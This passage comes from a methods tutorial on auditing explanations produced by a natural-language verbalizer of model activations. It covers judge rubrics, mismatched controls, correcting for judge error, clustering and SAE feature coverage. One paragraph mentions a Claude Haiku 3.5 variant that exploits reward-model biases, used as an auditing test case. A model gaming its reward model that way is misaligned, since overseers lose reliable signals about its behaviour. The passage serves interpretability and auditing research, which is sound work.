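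The sample has equal numbers of each type of position, so its average doesn't reflect how common each type is in the documents. Suppose the hit rates are 50% at content words, 40% at function words and 30% at punctuation, for a sample average of 40%. If the three types make up 45%, 40% and 15% of all positions, the rate for the documents as a whole is 0.45 × 50% + 0.40 × 40% + 0.15 × 30%, or 43%. The rest of the example uses the unweighted 40% to keep the arithmetic simple.

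The auditor then samples two explanations of each activation, which gives 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 explanations, or about 156,000 tokens at 130 tokens each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample from the verbalizer at temperature 1, so repeated explanations differ. A claim that appears in only one of the two is more likely to be a guess, although a claim that appears in both may just be one the verbalizer often produces.

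### Splitting the explanations and judging the claims

One model splits each explanation into the smallest claims that can be true or false on their own. It shouldn't see the source text, or it might drop or soften claims that the text contradicts. At five claims per explanation, the example has 6,000 claims.

A second model, the judge, receives one claim and the source text up to the position of the activation. The rubric below uses an invented text: "The ferry to Skye was cancelled on Tuesday because of high winds, and passengers".

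| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The text states the claim or clearly implies it. Quote the words. | The text concerns disrupted travel |
| Contradicted | The text rules the claim out. Quote the words. | The ferry sailed on Tuesday |
| Unsupported | The text could have settled the claim but doesn't. | The passengers received refunds |
| Not checkable | No source text could settle the claim, because it concerns the model or what comes next. | The model is about to write a verb |

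Three more instructions prevent common mistakes. The judge should rely only on the text, so a true fact about Skye that the text doesn't mention is unsupported. A claim with two parts counts as supported only if both parts are. The judge should also mark each claim as a theme, a named entity or a detail, so that the auditor can report each type separately.

The auditor also pairs each claim with a different document, cut at the same type of position, and the judge scores these mismatched pairs as controls. The judge should receive matched and mismatched pairs in random order, with nothing to indicate which is which, because that information could lead it to score the controls lower.

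The "not checkable" label depends on the claim and not on the text, so the judge should use it about equally often in both groups. If the judge doesn't, the two hit rates have different denominators, and the auditor should fix the rubric before going further.

In the example, the judge finds 3,600 of the 6,000 claims checkable. It labels 1,440 of these supported, 720 contradicted and 1,440 unsupported, so the hit rate is 1,440/3,600, or 40%. The hit rate for the mismatched controls is 12%.

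### Cues that give the answer away

Hiding which items are controls doesn't help if the judge can recognise them some other way. NLA explanations usually describe the last token. If the judge saw a whole explanation that ended by discussing "rhythmic" next to a text that ended in "passengers", it would see that they didn't match and could reject every claim without checking any of them. Giving the judge one claim at a time mostly prevents this. Claims about the last token should still have their own row in the results, since the auditor can read that token in the transcript.

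In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such a cue in fuzzing, a common test of SAE labels. A language model reads a feature's label and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, the stored texts that activated a feature were almost always cropped so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

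The stored data didn't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code, with some uncertainty about their exact positions. A rule that used only the number of marks, not their positions, still scored 0.969. Someone could therefore pass the test without reading the labels, but this doesn't show that the language models did. In the few cases where the middle-token cue pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it.

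Chen recommends reporting any score next to the best rule that ignores the explanation and next to a control with shuffled explanations. The mismatched pairs already serve as the shuffled control. For the first comparison, the auditor could try a rule that labels a claim supported whenever most of its content words appear in the text. If this rule agrees with nearly all of the judge's verdicts, the judge may be matching words too. The auditor can test that with a few planted claims, such as "The ferry to Skye caused high winds on Tuesday." This claim repeats most of the words in the text, but a careful judge would not mark it as supported.

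### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly supported claims that the judge labels supported. Specificity is the share of all other checkable claims to which it gives some other label. If the true hit rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$\text{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

because it catches most of the supported claims and wrongly adds some of the others. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

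$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

To measure the judge's errors, people label a random sample of checkable claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the example, they label 300 claims and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected hit rate is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 41%. For the controls it is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 8%.

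The correction barely changes the main result because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at 40%. It matters more for the controls, where few claims are true and wrongly accepted ones make up a large part of the total. The remaining 8% are claims that also happen to fit the wrong text, such as "the text is in English".

The corrected control rate is also very sensitive to the specificity estimate. If the true specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.95, the corrected control rate would be zero and the main hit rate 36%. The judge may also make different mistakes on matched and mismatched pairs, or on themes and details. People should therefore label some controls as well, and the auditor should correct each level separately if there are enough labels.

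### Allowing for clustering

The 3,600 checkable claims come from only 200 documents, or 18 per document. Claims about the same document tend to be right or wrong together. If the verbalizer describes a ferry notice as an airline notice, several claims will be wrong for the same reason, probably in both samples and at more than one position.

The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. For $m$ claims per document with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, it is

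$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 18 claims and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.2 = 4.4, so the 3,600 claims carry about as much information as 820 independent ones. If we treated the claims as independent, the standard error of the 40% would be √(0.4 × 0.6/3,600), or 0.8 points. Multiplying by √4.4 corrects this to 1.7 points.

Dividing by 0.85 to correct the hit rate also raises its standard error to 2.0 points. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were estimated from only 300 claims, and including their uncertainty raises the standard error to about 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the corrected hit rate is therefore about 36% to 46%.

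Adding documents helps much more than adding samples. Generating four explanations per position instead of two would double the cost and reduce the 1.7 points only to 1.6. Spending the same amount on 200 more documents would reduce them to 1.2.

Real documents won't all have 18 checkable claims, and nobody knows the correlation in advance. A bootstrap avoids both problems. The auditor draws 200 documents at random with replacement, keeps all the claims from each, recomputes the hit rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of these hit rates estimates the standard error. The same method works for the difference between matched and mismatched rates.

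### Checking the feature labels

The second half of the audit compares explanations with the SAE features active at the same position. This comparison depends on the features' labels, many of which are poor. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, has a page for feature 78 of Gemma-3-27B at layer 41. A small Gemini model wrote its label, and the page lists no score for it.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random features from layer 31 of the same model by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly shared no clear pattern. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of all 200) and inaccurate for 22.

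Roughly a hundred features are active at each position in the labelled SAE at layer 41. If 11.5% were typical, only about a dozen would have usable labels. The true number may be higher, because Meng and colleagues found that good labels were more common among low-numbered features, which the SAE's training prioritises. An auditor would have to check the labels at layer 41 to find out.

Meng and colleagues use a reasonable filter for feature labels. A judge reads up to twelve texts that strongly activate a feature, then scores the pattern's consistency and the label's specificity from 1 to 5. Its instructions usually cap labels such as "words with subsequent context" at 2 for specificity. A stricter second round requires at least a 4 on both scores and a label that fits at least seven of eight texts. Meng and colleagues inspected 50 labels that passed and found them generally sound.

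A label can also be roughly right but too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". An explanation about clothing would match this label but have nothing to do with the feature.

Different features can have the same label, too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. About 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, some of these 101 were active in algebra, for example, and others in scientific writing. Common tests of a label don't detect such differences. They check only whether the label predicts when a feature is active, so "plural nouns" could pass for all 101.

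That figure probably overstates the problem for this audit. Nearly half of the 722 features share fifteen labels, all about grammar or pronouns, and many of the duplicates are in different layers or models. Still, one sentence in an explanation could match several features with the same label. The simplest remedy is to merge identical labels at each position before counting. For important features, McCann proposes a stricter test, which checks whether the label can distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate only a similar one.

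### Computing coverage

Suppose 20 active features remain at a position after filtering and merging. The auditor mixes their labels with 20 others from features that were active in a different document but not in this one. A judge receives the explanation and the shuffled list of 40 labels, without the source text, and marks every label whose content the explanation mentions. This blind test measures both coverage and its mismatched baseline.

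In the example, the judge marks an average of 3 of the 20 active features and 1 of the 20 others. Coverage is therefore 15%, against a baseline of 5%. The baseline is above zero because some labels, such as "formal writing", match many explanations.

The matching rule has a large effect on these numbers. To score their own explanations, Meng and colleagues used a judge that also accepted broader, narrower and closely associated concepts. Under that rule, an explanation that mentions boats might get credit for a feature about ferries, ports or the sea. A stricter rule would require the explanation to convey at least what the label states. The auditor has to use the same rule for both halves of the list.

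The 15% covers only the features with usable labels, not everything in the activation.

### Content that the features miss

An inactive feature is weak evidence that the content is absent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then measured how often the feature was active on them. Among 1,347 features that scored well on interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual texts, so the failures usually weren't caused by a poor match.

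This is only about 6% of the features with good scores, but the study had first excluded 79% of the features it sampled, including rare ones. It also found that larger SAEs had less sensitive features on average. Tian and colleagues describe one known cause of low sensitivity: a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Under a strict rule, an explanation that correctly mentions mathematics would then have no match.

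An SAE can also lack a feature for the concept an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an SAE for the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits biases in reward models. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which the NLA's explanations mentioned. An auditor who assumed the SAE was complete would have counted a correct explanation as a confabulation.

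For this reason, the audit uses features to measure coverage and never to mark a claim as false. Feature labels also tend to miss content that depends on distant text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) generated labels from 32-token snippets, and they expect this to work badly for features that depend on longer passages. For example, a suspicion that builds up over a long conversation would be hard to label this way.

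### Adding probes

Probes can fill some of these gaps for properties that the auditor chooses in advance, such as the topic, the language or whether the text is a chat. The auditor fits each probe on activations from the same layer, using documents outside the 200, and measures its accuracy on a further held-out set. The audit should use only probes that do well on that set. Retraining the audited model with RECAP would make some facts easier to probe, but the auditor would then be auditing a different model.

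A probe is most useful for claims that the text doesn't support, such as the one about Texas in the Dallas sentence. The probe might only be responding to the word "Dallas", though, so the auditor should also test it on sentences where Dallas is a person's first name. Claims that a probe supports belong in a separate row and shouldn't raise the hit rate for the source text.

Neither a probe nor an active feature shows that the model uses the information. Puri and colleagues test this by changing a feature's strength and measuring how often the concept then appears in the model's output:

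$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength tested. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and in 40% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. A score of zero means the feature may track the concept without affecting what the model writes about it.

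The reverse also happens. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A label based only on those texts could easily miss what the feature does. An auditor can't run interventions on every feature, but should run them on any that supports an important conclusion.

### Reporting hit rate and coverage together

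Hit rate alone rewards vague explanations, and coverage alone rewards long lists of guesses. The table compares the verbalizer from the example with two other invented ones and gives the mismatched rate in brackets.

| Verbalizer | Hit rate | Coverage | Failed claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the example | 41% (8%) | 15% (5%) | 1.8 |
| Vague | 90% (85%) | 10% (9%) | 0.3 |
| Guesses widely | 20% (12%) | 30% (20%) | 9.6 |

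The vague verbalizer has by far the best hit rate, but its claims fit the wrong text almost as well. Once we subtract the mismatched rates, its hit rate is 5 points and its coverage is 1 point, compared with 33 and 10 for the verbalizer in the example. The verbalizer that guesses widely also has 10 points of coverage, but a reader has to get through nearly ten failed claims per explanation to find the useful ones.

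An audit should therefore report both differences, with their intervals, and the number of failed claims. I would not combine them into one score, because the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone looking for leads can tolerate more false claims than someone deciding whether to release a model. The report should also give the number of claims the judge couldn't check (2,400 of 6,000 in the example), since these often include the ones about the model's reasoning.

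Beating an unrelated text is a fairly easy test, as Denamganaï found with explanations of other conversations. A second set of controls, drawn from documents on the same topic, makes the test harder, much like the closely related pairs Lek and colleagues used. Suppose the corrected hit rate for these controls is 25%. The gap then shrinks from 33 points to 16, so about half of the original advantage came from getting the general subject right. An auditor who wants to rely on names or figures should use the smaller gap, preferably calculated for entity and detail claims alone.
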